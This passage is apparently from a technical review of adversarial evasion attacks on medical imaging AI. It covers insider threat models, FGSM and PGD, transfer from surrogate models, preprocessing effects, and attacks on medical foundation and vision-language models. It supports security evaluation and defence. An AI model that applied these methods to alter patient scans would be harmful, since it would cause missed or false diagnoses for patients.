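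The accuracy of the researcher's gradients depends on what the vendor changed during the year. If the vendor retrained the model, the old gradients only approximate the current ones. If the update changed only the threshold or the conversion, the researcher's weights and gradients are still current, and the researcher is in much the same position as the engineer. The hospital cannot tell from a new version number which of these happened. The researcher may also have helped assemble the training data, which would make it easier to build a closer surrogate. But the researcher would still need a way to alter the scan.

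The radiologist has what Chang and colleagues call "explanation access", the ability to see a system's explanations of its results. They treat it as a separate capability and note that attackers can use it to strengthen other attacks. A map of the toy model that showed only magnitudes would show that the third pixel has the most influence, followed by the first and then the second, but not which pixels to brighten and which to darken. Even three pixels allow eight combinations. A radiologist who knows nothing else about the model is close to a black-box attacker, while one who also knows the model family and has a surrogate is grey-box by Chang and colleagues' definition.

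The federated partner can be a white-box, grey-box or black-box attacker. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) assigns these labels according to how the participants train. If they all train and use one shared model, a malicious participant has the victim's exact weights and is white-box. If they share what they learn but adapt their models to their own data, the attacker is grey-box. If each trains alone, the attacker is black-box. An outsider is black-box in all three arrangements.

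Kim and colleagues also split a collection of small everyday photographs among 40 participants and measured how closely the participants' gradients matched. On their scale, where 0 means a perfect match, the average difference was 0 for a shared model, 0.78 for adapted models and 1.31 for models trained separately. The scale gives a way to measure how "grey" a grey-box setting is, although the figures may differ for medical scans.

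Some federated systems might share only part of a model. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) defines grey-box as a setting where the attacker has the weights of the "exposed" layers but not those of the "secret" layers. The paper is about privacy attacks, but the arrangement would also matter for evasion, because a partner who lacks some of the weights cannot compute the exact gradient by back-propagation.

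Kim and colleagues' main example is a spam filter. A participant who has worked out a message that fools the filter can email it to the victim. A hospital partner has no such easy way to send inputs to another hospital's model, so the white-box label may make this partner look more dangerous than they are.

### Attempts, time and access to the image

Attackers without the weights usually need many attempts. According to NIST, recent query-based methods can succeed with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number for an online service that answers automatically, but a patient's X-ray normally goes through the hospital's AI once. A threat model that allows hundreds of queries therefore assumes the attacker can submit test images outside the normal clinical route. An insider with the weights does not need this access because they can test alterations on another computer, though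 they may still have only one attempt against the complete system.

The gradient differs from scan to scan, so an attacker cannot prepare the exact alteration before the scan exists. To alter a particular patient's X-ray, the attacker must obtain the image, compute the alteration and substitute the altered version before the model reads it. A system as quick as the one in Mardin would usually leave only a few minutes for this, and the main difficulty is getting access to the image in time. Altering an older scan does not change the AI result unless the hospital runs the analysis again.

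This time limit does not apply to every attack. NIST describes "universal" perturbations, which an attacker can prepare in advance and add to most images, and Dong and colleagues cite research that applied them to medical scans. A threat model should therefore specify whether the attacker computes a new perturbation for each patient or reuses one.

A threat model should also specify the attacker's goal in more detail than papers often do. Guo and colleagues and Kim and colleagues studied untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer counts as a success. An insider is more likely to want one particular error, such as a missed collapsed lung, with the other findings unchanged, which can be much harder to achieve. In the moderate grey-box test from *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, attacks lowered the defended model's accuracy but failed to force a chosen answer.

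The attacker's ability to alter the image is probably the assumption that papers most often leave unstated. Suciu and colleagues noted in 2018 that a study of evasion could consider the attacker's knowledge of features, algorithms and training data but omit leverage, meaning what the attacker can modify. Most of the definitions above also omit it. Raff and colleagues are a partial exception, since they specify that a black-box attacker can change data only before it reaches the system.

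*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) notes that a malicious attack would require someone to manipulate the image before the model reads it, compromise the image-processing infrastructure, or change data as they pass between systems. In a typical experiment, researchers skip this step and give the altered image directly to the classifier. This is a reasonable way to test a model or a defense, but the resulting success rate measures only how often an altered image works once it has reached the model, not how likely an insider is to get it there.

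## How a gradient is used to alter a medical image

An attacker who has the gradient for a scan knows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the model's loss. The two standard attacks use this information, one in a single step and the other in many small steps.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

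x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, x_adv the altered one, y the correct answer, L the loss and ε the perturbation budget. ∇ₓL(x, y) is the gradient, with one entry per pixel. The sign function replaces positive entries with +1 and negative entries with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient therefore changes by exactly ε, in the direction that raises the loss.

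The formula does not use the size of each gradient entry because the limit on changes applies to each pixel separately. Changing one pixel less does not let an attacker change another more.

A linear model shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose the model reads an X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels (50,176 in all), with brightness from 0 to 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The patient has the finding, and the model gives a score of 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82. The attacker may change each pixel by 1/255, one step on the 8-bit scale.

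FGSM darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, but together they lower it by

50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.97

The score falls to −0.47 and the probability to 0.39, so with a threshold of 0.5 the model now reports the finding as absent.

The three-pixel toy model from earlier has much larger weights (2, −1 and 3), but the same budget could lower its score by only 6/255, or about 0.02. In general, the largest possible change is εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the change in score can grow with the number of pixels even though no single pixel changes by more than ε.

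Random changes mostly cancel out. If each of the 50,176 pixels went up or down by 1/255 at random, the score would typically move by about 0.009, less than 1/200 of the FGSM effect. Real networks can behave similarly. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that random noise of up to 20 grey levels barely reduced the accuracy of seven models on tissue images, while an optimized pattern within the same limit severely reduced it.

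### Where real networks differ

For a linear model, FGSM makes the most damaging change the budget allows, although it can't make a black pixel darker or a white pixel brighter. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the pixels change, so directions that were right for the original image may be wrong partway through the alteration.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for this not to matter much. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption. Many networks divide the space of possible images into a huge number of regions and are exactly linear only within each one. The FGSM changes crossed many regions and tended to cross more than random changes did. The linear argument still explains how tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't fully describe how a network responds to them.

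Dong and colleagues describe another explanation for why adversarial images exist, in which models learn patterns that do help them predict the right answer but that a small alteration can easily disrupt. On this view, the weakness comes partly from the training data.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to deal with a changing gradient is to take smaller steps and recompute it after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this attack, known as projected gradient descent (PGD):

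xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

xₜ is the image after t steps, and α is the step size, normally smaller than ε. Π is the projection, which returns any pixel that has gone beyond the budget to the nearest permitted value. For example, if a pixel started at 120 with a budget of 2 and a step takes it to 123, the projection puts it back to 122. Without the projection, many small steps could add up to a large and visible change. A single step of size ε from the original image is just FGSM.

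A network's loss has many separate peaks, so PGD could stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images of handwritten digits and small photographs. The attack ended at many different altered images, but their losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This evidence comes from small images rather than scans, but it helps explain why PGD became a standard test. A model tested only against FGSM may be less secure than its defender believes.

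### Choosing the error

Both formulas raise the loss for the correct answer, so they are untargeted: any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong answer and lowers its loss instead. The single-step version is

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y_target))

where y_target is the chosen answer. For a single yes-or-no finding there is only one wrong answer, so the two attacks are equivalent. They differ when a model chooses among several diseases.

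An example in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* shows why the difference matters. The original X-ray was labeled "effusion" (fluid around the lung). The model reported no finding after either FGSM or PGD, but after a third attack it reported emphysema, a different lung disease. All three count as untargeted successes, but an insider who wanted the patient to appear healthy would have failed with the third.

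### Are medical images easier to attack?

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, carried out an influential early comparison with ordinary photographs. They trained a common image network, ResNet-50, on three yes-or-no tasks and attacked it with full access to its weights. These are the percentages of test images that the models classified correctly with ε = 1/255:

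| Task | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease, retinal photographs | 91.03 | 1.15 | 0.00 |
| Collapsed lung, chest X-rays | 93.99 | 1.90 | 0.00 |
| Melanoma, skin photographs | 87.62 | 29.98 | 0.43 |

The changes may have been even smaller than they look. Ma and colleagues scaled the pixel values to run from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1. If they applied the budget to these scaled values, a budget of 1/255 lets each pixel change by only half a step on the 8-bit scale.

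They say attacks on photographs, by contrast, often need more than 8/255. But that figure is for targeted attacks, while their own attacks were untargeted and had only one wrong answer to reach, so the true gap is probably smaller than eightfold.

The chest X-ray model was also poor before any attack, with an AUC of only 0.61. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random image with the finding higher than a random image without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The model's 94 percent accuracy probably reflects a test set in which most patients had no collapsed lung. Fooling this model is weaker evidence than fooling one that could reliably detect a collapsed lung.

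Ma and colleagues offered two explanations for the greater vulnerability. One was that medical images can have complex biological textures, which make the gradient large over more of the image. They considered this only a partial answer, because some photographs have complex textures too. Their main explanation was that developers use networks designed for large collections of varied photographs on much simpler medical tasks. Such a network can fit the training data in a way that makes the loss rise very steeply when an image changes slightly. Their plots of the loss around example images were much steeper for medical images than for photographs, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove that network size was the cause.

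The attacks were also easy to detect. Several detectors examined the network's internal features, which are the intermediate results it computes before its answer. The best type separated altered from unaltered images with an AUC above 0.99 on all three tasks. On photographs, comparable detectors often scored below 0.80 against some attacks. Ma and colleagues thought the attacks on medical images were easier to detect because the alterations affected large areas outside the lesion, which produced unusual features. They expected that attacks on the diseased area might be harder to detect. The attacks in these tests were also not designed to avoid the detectors.

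### Changing only the lesion

*LatAtk* (Li, Huang et al., 2025) describes an attack of this kind. One network outlines the lesion, and another alters the image only inside that outline. The second network learns to cause a misclassification and shift the classifier's attention while preserving the lesion's fine texture.

The attack succeeded an average of 89 percent of the time on retinal photographs sorted into two classes, but only 37 percent on skin images. These averages include attacks on models other than the one used to design the alterations, so they aren't directly comparable with Ma and colleagues' results. The paper gives the maximum perturbation as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. On a scale from 0 to 1, these are about 2.5 and 25 grey levels, so it is hard to judge how subtle the attack was. The researchers measured concealment by how similar the altered and original images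 looked, rather than with detectors like those of Ma and colleagues.

An attack restricted to a lesion has to change each pixel more, because fewer pixels contribute to the change in score. If the lesion covered 5 percent of the image in the linear example, changing each of its pixels by one grey level would lower the score by only 0.1, so the attacker would need more than 15 levels to bring the score below zero. A real classifier probably responds more strongly to the lesion than to other areas, which would reduce this number. But the larger changes would be in the part of the image that a radiologist examines most closely.

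The attack in *When Background Matters* instead alters the background of a scan to draw a model's attention away from the clinically important area. A defender therefore probably cannot check just one region and ignore the rest.

### Attacks that use an image generator

The third attack in the effusion example rebuilds the whole X-ray instead of adding a pattern to its pixels. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. The generator compresses the original X-ray, adds noise, and then removes the noise, guided by a short text description. The attacker leaves the classifier and the generator unchanged and uses gradients to adjust the numbers that represent this text until the classifier misreads the rebuilt X-ray.

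The attack lowered the AUC of three models that detect many chest diseases at once from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49, about the same as random guessing. The rebuilt images were also more similar to the originals than those made with FGSM or PGD, according to standard measures of image similarity.

But the comparison with PGD is doubtful. On one model for detecting a single disease, PGD lowered the AUC only from 0.756 to 0.745, and on some models it did less damage than FGSM. PGD should normally be stronger than FGSM at the same budget, and Ma and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy to almost zero. The PGD attacks in this study may have been poorly tuned. The results show that an image generator can produce effective adversarial images, but not that it is better than a well-run pixel attack.

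This kind of attack has no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change, so ε doesn't describe it. It may also change the correct answer. If the generator removes the visible signs of a disease, a model that reports a healthy lung may be correct about the new image. The risk is more obvious in *CoRPA* (2025), a chest X-ray attack in which researchers change medical concepts in the patient's report and generate an image to match. Only a clinician can judge whether the diagnosis in such an image has stayed the same.

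### Current medical foundation models

Many newer systems rely on foundation models, large models that developers train on broad collections of data and then adapt to many tasks. The evidence so far suggests that this broader training does not make them harder to fool.

*Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) examines image tokenizers, which many of these systems use to turn an image into a sequence of codes. A later model can read the codes directly or read a picture rebuilt from them. The researchers attacked four tokenizers using chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images.

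The first attack used gradients from both the tokenizer and a classifier that read the rebuilt images. With a budget of one 8-bit grey level, the classifier's average AUC fell from 0.85–0.95 to 0.013 or less, which means it scored almost every diseased image lower than almost every healthy one. Classifiers that read the tokenizer's codes directly were much less affected.

The second attack needed only the tokenizer's public weights and no knowledge of the diagnosis. It did little harm to classifiers given the reconstructed images, but with MedITok, a tokenizer trained on medical images, it lowered the AUC of a classifier given the codes from 0.919 to 0.239. With UniTok, which has the same architecture but was trained on general data, the AUC fell only from 0.907 to 0.721. Medical training gave no protection in this comparison, though other differences in training may have contributed to the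 gap.

Loughzali and colleagues also used the second attack on LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images and uses MedITok. With a budget of four grey levels, only 1 percent of its answers remained correct. In one case it described advanced diabetic disease in a healthy retina. The test used only 20 images from each of the three collections, but the effect was too large to be due to chance.

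The pathology models that Wang and colleagues tested were also vulnerable. An alteration designed for specific tissue images reduced accuracy on those images from 97.37 percent to zero, but accuracy on other images stayed at 95 percent. A universal perturbation, which is the same for every image, reduced accuracy to 12.27 percent, close to random guessing among the nine tissue types. However, the limit on the alteration was 20 grey levels, perhaps 40 times the limit Ma and colleagues used, so the result doesn't show that these models are as fragile as theirs.

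There is less evidence on models that combine images with general conversation. In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) attacked MedGemma, a medical model with public weights, and succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. They used only 18 cancer images, so the exact rate is uncertain.

Some current robustness tests leave out gradient attacks. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), which tests chest X-ray models, uses only attacks that need no gradient, on the grounds that a realistic attacker can usually query a medical system but not see inside it. This is sensible for outsiders, but a hospital concerned about an engineer who has the model's weights would need a test that includes gradient attacks.

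### What happens to the alteration in a medical file

Most of these experiments altered small images already prepared for the network. The images were 224 × 224 pixels in the studies by Ma and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, and 256 × 256 in the study by Loughzali and colleagues. An insider who alters the archived scan must also consider how the file stores brightness and how the hospital's software converts it.

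The first issue is rounding, because an attack calculates with decimals while an image file normally stores whole numbers. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) describes how the image a real system receives can therefore differ from the adversarial image the attacker computed. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner reported that rounding rarely mattered for FGSM with changes of 10 percent of the brightness range, but did matter for their own attack, which made much smaller changes. They therefore rounded every image before checking whether the attack had succeeded.

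In an 8-bit file, rounding removes any change of less than half a grey level. In the linear example, a budget of 0.4 levels would lower the score from 1.5 to 0.71, but saving the image would round every pixel back to its original value and restore the original score.

An archive file with more bits per pixel can preserve smaller changes. For example, half an 8-bit level is eight steps in a 12-bit file. When the software converts the file to 8 bits, about half the pixels will cross a rounding boundary and change by a full level, while the rest won't change, so the average change is still half a level. In the linear example, the total effect on the score would be about the same as without rounding, so a hospital can't rely on conversion to 8 bits to remove an attack.

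CT scans go through another conversion, called windowing. A CT scan records density in Hounsfield units, from about −1,024 to 3,071, whereas most image networks take 256 levels, as *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation* explains. The software therefore selects a range of densities and spreads it across those grey levels. Densities below the range become black, and those above it become white.

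*Accurate and Efficient Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification* uses three such windows for brain scans. The narrowest covers 80 Hounsfield units, so a change of one unit moves a pixel by about three grey levels. In the widest, which covers 380 units, the same change moves a pixel by less than one level. A small change to dense bone has no effect in any of the three, because bone is already white. If the file stores only whole units, the smallest change in the narrowest window is about three grey levels, which is more than the budgets Ma and colleagues needed. An attacker could compensate by changing fewer pixels.

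Radiologists also adjust the window while reading a scan. *Image-Level Data Augmentation for Radiomics-Based Classification* notes that this changes the display but not the stored values. Adjusting the window therefore wouldn't remove an alteration from the file or affect the AI's input.

Next, the software usually shrinks the image. *Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers* gives a typical example in which the software applies a window, converts the scan to 8 bits, rescales the values, pads the image to a square and resizes it to 224 × 224. If an archived X-ray measures 2,240 × 2,240 pixels and the software averages blocks, each pixel the model receives is the average of 100 archived ones. Averaging cancels a fine pattern that brightens half of those pixels and darkens the other half equally, while preserving a change that moves all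 100 in the same direction. Resizing therefore disrupts an alteration designed without knowledge of it, but an attacker who knows the resizing method can allow for it.

Compression has a similarly mixed effect. Lossless compression preserves every pixel. JPEG is usually lossy. It describes small blocks of the image as combinations of patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. *Feature Distillation* (2018) explains that this rounding can erase an alteration smaller than the rounding step. But if the original strength is close to a rounding boundary, the alteration can push it across, and the resulting change is larger than the one the attacker made.

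In the study of text-guided attacks, JPEG compression helped only slightly. For one multi-disease model, it raised the AUC from 0.50 to 0.53 on PGD images and from 0.44 to 0.46 on images from the diffusion attack, compared with 0.80 on unaltered images. Stronger compression might remove more of an attack, but Dong and colleagues warn that signs of disease often occupy only a few pixels, so heavy processing can remove them too.

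## How much an attack loses when knowledge of the model is partial

An attacker who uses a surrogate model's gradient depends on transfer, which occurs when an adversarial image made on one model also works against another. Transfer is often incomplete, and how much less effective the attack becomes depends largely on how similar the two models' gradients are.

### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out this relationship. They measure transfer by the loss of the target (the model under attack) on the altered image. If g is the target's gradient and the alteration δ is small, the target's loss rises by approximately

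δ · g

To calculate this, multiply the change in each pixel by the target's gradient at that pixel, and add the results. The attacker chooses δ using the surrogate's gradient, ĝ, but the target's gradient determines the effect. If the budget limits the overall size of the alteration, the attacker achieves this fraction of the increase that full access would give:

R = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, in which case the attack has no effect.

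Demontis and colleagues identified two other factors. One is the size of the target's gradient, which limits what any attacker can achieve, with or without the weights. The other is the stability of the surrogate. If training on a different sample of data would change the surrogate's loss a lot, the attack may exploit quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. Simpler surrogates tended to work better for this reason. Experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and face photographs supported the analysis, but none used medical images.

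Even two models with the same design and training data can have different gradients. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) compared medical models whose training differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, and found that their gradient saliency maps differed noticeably. An insider who repeated the vendor's training with a different seed would therefore get only an approximation of the deployed model's gradient.

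### The linear example with a surrogate

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Suppose the surrogate gives the right sign on a share q of the pixels in the earlier linear example. Those pixels lower the score as the attacker intends, while the remaining share, 1 − q, raises it by the same amount per pixel. The attack therefore achieves

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

of the effect it would have with the exact gradient.

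In that example, the original score was 1.5, and the exact gradient lowered it by 1.97 with a budget of 1/255. If the surrogate is right on 80 percent of pixels, the factor is 0.6 and the score falls by 1.18, to 0.32, so the model still reports the finding. The decision changes only if q is above about 88 percent with this budget, or above 69 percent with a budget of 2/255.

| Share of signs that are right | Fraction of the full effect | Smallest budget that changes the decision, in grey levels |
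|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 0 | None |

An attacker with partial knowledge therefore needs a larger perturbation. The increase is small for a good surrogate and grows steeply as q approaches 50 percent, the value that guessing would give. The example assumes all weights are the same size. In a real network, a wrong sign matters less on a pixel with a small gradient.

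In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) ran a similar test on a real network with 1,000 everyday photographs. They gave FGSM the right sign for a random 20 percent of the values in each image and random signs for the rest. About half of the random signs were right by chance, so q was about 60 percent. The attack still fooled the classifier on more than 60 percent of the photographs.

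The budget was large, though, at 0.05, or about 13 grey levels if brightness ran from 0 to 1. According to the linear formula, this attack should be about as strong as one with the exact gradient and a budget of 2.5 levels, so its success isn't surprising. An attacker with a poor gradient can still succeed by making a larger, more conspicuous change to the image.

### An independently trained copy

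Finlayson and colleagues compared full access with a surrogate on their three medical tasks. They started each model from a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then fine-tuned it on medical images. For the surrogate, they trained a second model independently with the same architecture. They used PGD with a budget of 0.02. These are the percentages of images that the target classified correctly:

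| Images | Diabetic eye disease | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| Altered with full access | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Altered using the copy | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |

Partial knowledge of the model made the attack barely less effective on retinal photographs but considerably less effective on skin photographs. An insider relying on a copy of the model would also not know in advance on which images the attack would fail, which matters if there is only one chance to submit the altered image.

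The target performed slightly worse than its accuracy suggests. Its AUC on images made with the copy was below 0.10 on all three tasks, so it usually scored healthy images higher than diseased ones. Moving the decision threshold would not have made its results useful.

Finlayson and colleagues also tested adversarial patches, conspicuous patterns that cover part of an image and can work on any scan. Patches made on the copy reduced accuracy to below 10 percent on all three tasks. For melanoma, accuracy fell to 1.4 percent, compared with 37.9 percent under the subtle attack. A visible alteration can therefore make up for missing knowledge of the model, but a radiologist who opened the image would probably notice it.

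### Shared pretraining, architecture and training data

The copy in that experiment was a very good surrogate because it shared the target's architecture and pretraining. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, varied these two factors separately. They tested two common architectures, Inception-v3 and Densenet-121, on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and images of lymph node tissue. Their attacker could not query the target and could change each pixel by at most 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 grey levels.

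The next table gives the AUC of targets pretrained on ImageNet, averaged over the FGSM and PGD attacks and over both architectures. A lower AUC means the attacks transferred better.

| Surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, also pretrained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different architecture, also pretrained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
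| Same architecture, not pretrained | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, not pretrained | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

On retinal photographs, shared pretraining mattered much more than shared architecture. Attacks made with a pretrained surrogate reduced the AUC to 0.24 even though its architecture differed from the target's, while attacks made with a surrogate that had the target's architecture but no pretraining reduced it only to 0.80. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretrained models stay similar because they keep some of what they learned from ImageNet. Identical starting weights can't be the whole explanation, since the effect also appeared between models with different architectures.

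The effect was smaller on chest X-rays. On tissue images, attacks transferred better between two models trained from scratch (0.41) than between two pretrained ones (0.61). Pretraining had not improved accuracy on the tissue task, so the pretrained models may have retained little of what they learned from it.

To test the effect of training data, Bortsova and colleagues trained models from scratch on separate halves of each dataset:

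| Surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same architecture, part of other half | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different architecture, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The two halves came from the same source and were about the same size, yet using the other half clearly weakened the attack when the architectures matched. Images from two different hospitals would probably differ more than these halves did. Bortsova and colleagues conclude that private training data makes a system harder to attack, but they assume the attacker is an outsider, not a researcher who helped to assemble the data.

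An insider may also have a better surrogate than any in these experiments. If a vendor starts each update from the previous version's weights, last year's model and the current one have far more in common than ImageNet pretraining. The older model's gradients may therefore be closer to the deployed model's than those of an independently trained copy.

A public pretrained network can be a useful surrogate even without fine-tuning. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) covers 352 models from 21 families of pretrained networks and about 20,000 surrogate-target pairs. Attacks that used only the public network generally worked better than those that used limited knowledge of how the developer had fine-tuned it. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes this study, adds that these attacks outperformed strong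 query-based methods and came close to matching attacks with full access to the model. The name of the pretrained network may therefore be more useful to an attacker than some details that a vendor keeps secret.

### When the larger perturbation becomes visible

Bortsova and colleagues also varied the budget, using models trained from scratch on the same images. On chest X-rays, PGD lowered the AUC from 0.75 to 0.65 with a budget of about one grey level, to 0.57 with 2.5 levels and to 0.45 with nearly 8. When they shuffled the same pixel changes into random positions, the AUC never fell below 0.74, so the pattern of changes caused nearly all of the drop in AUC.

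The lead researchers compared altered and original images side by side. At 2.5 levels, they could see a subtle change on chest X-rays, but the change was barely visible on retinal and tissue images. They concluded that attacks with partial knowledge became visible before they were highly effective, so medical systems may be harder to attack than the full-access experiments by Ma and colleagues suggest.

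This conclusion is too reassuring for pretrained models. A barely visible change of 2.5 levels reduced the pretrained retinal model's AUC to 0.00 when the surrogate shared its architecture and pretraining. The visual test was also informal. A radiologist knows better what a normal X-ray looks like, but doesn't usually have the unaltered original for comparison. Bortsova and colleagues recommend a blinded study with medical experts.

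### Insiders and outsiders in federated learning

Kim and colleagues measured an insider's advantage more directly by attacking the same federated system from inside and outside. The insider was one of the 40 participants and made adversarial images on the model that participant had received. The outsider trained a separate surrogate. These are the shares of images classified correctly on the everyday photographs described earlier, a collection called CIFAR-10:

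| Participants' models | Unaltered | Insider's attack | Outsider's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Personalized models | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Separately trained models | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| One shared model, adversarially trained | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

With one ordinary shared model, the insider had almost no advantage because the outsider nearly always succeeded too. The gap was wider on photographs of faces, where accuracy was 0.00 under the insider's attack and 0.13 under the outsider's.

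The gap was much wider after adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial images to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. The outsider reduced that model's accuracy only from 0.80 to 0.77, but the insider reduced it to 0.30. A hospital that tested the model only against outsiders would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance to attacks by staff and partners.

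When participants trained separately, the insider had little information to use in an attack, but each participant had too little data to train a good model. Personalized models were a compromise between accuracy and resistance to attack. Attacks on them succeeded more often when several participants combined their gradients, so collusion can recover some of the information that personalization hides.

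None of these data were medical. Kim and colleagues also limited the total change to each image rather than the change to each pixel, so their limit isn't directly comparable with the values of ε above.

*Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023) simulated three hospitals that trained a shared model on brain MRI scans or lymph node tissue. Adversarial images made by one hospital often changed the diagnoses of the others' models, more often for tissue than for MRI. Adding noise to the models to protect patients' privacy only partly protected against the attack.

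The success rates in this study are a rough guide, because the models classified only 62 to 84 percent of unaltered images correctly and the researchers counted any changed diagnosis as a success, even if it went from wrong to right. In a follow-up, *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning*, Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023) found that information from earlier rounds of training helped attacks transfer to other participants.

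### What scores reveal about the gradient

An attacker who sees only the model's scores can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how much the score changes. In the three-pixel toy model, brightening the third pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, so the gradient at that pixel is 0.03 / 0.01 = 3.

Ilyas and colleagues calculate that repeating this for every pixel would take 268,204 queries on a standard photograph classifier with 268,203 input values. Faster methods produce a less precise estimate, which can be enough, as the experiment with random signs showed. Ilyas and colleagues' own method uses the fact that neighboring pixels tend to have similar gradients. It averaged 1,117 queries per successful attack and failed on 4.6 percent of images within a limit of 10,000 queries. The previous best method averaged 1,735 and failed on 22.2 percent.

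Normal clinical use doesn't allow this many queries, and these attacks also assume precise scores. In the toy model, brightening the third pixel by 0.01 raises the probability from 64.6 to 65.2 percent, so a display that rounds to whole numbers shows 65 both times. Rounding makes each query less informative, but an attacker may still be able to estimate the gradient by making changes large enough to move the displayed number.

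### What saliency maps reveal about the gradient

A saliency map can reveal much more than a score, depending on its type. If the software exports the raw, signed gradient for every pixel, the user can run FGSM on that scan without the weights.

Raw gradients can also reveal the model itself. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) start with a linear model, whose gradient is its list of weights, so a single gradient map reveals almost everything. For a two-layer network, they proved that the number of gradient queries needed depends on the size of the hidden layer (the intermediate step between input and output) and not on the number of pixels. An attacker who sees only predictions needs more queries, roughly the number of gradient queries multiplied by the number of pixels.

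In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, copying a model took orders of magnitude fewer queries when gradients were available. The accompanying proof doesn't extend to the much deeper networks that hospitals use. But an imperfect copy may be enough for an attack if its gradients are similar to the original model's.

*Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (2021) distinguishes several types of map, one of which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. In the toy model, the gradient is 2, −1 and 3 and the brightness values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so the map is 0.4, −0.5 and 2.7. Anyone who also has the image can divide the map by the brightness values to recover the gradient, which makes the map almost as revealing as the gradient itself. The gradient can't be recovered this way at black pixels, where the map is always zero.

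Class activation maps, such as Grad-CAM, are coarse and reveal far less. For a ResNet-50 with 224 × 224 pixel inputs, the map typically has 7 × 7 values before the software enlarges it. Those 49 values can't specify the sign of the gradient at each of 50,176 pixels, but they might help an attacker choose a region to perturb or check a surrogate model.

### Transfer to medical vision-language models

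Vision-language models answer written questions about images. They often use an image encoder, a network that converts the picture into numbers for the language model. Many encoders are public, so an attacker may have a useful surrogate without any access to the hospital's model.

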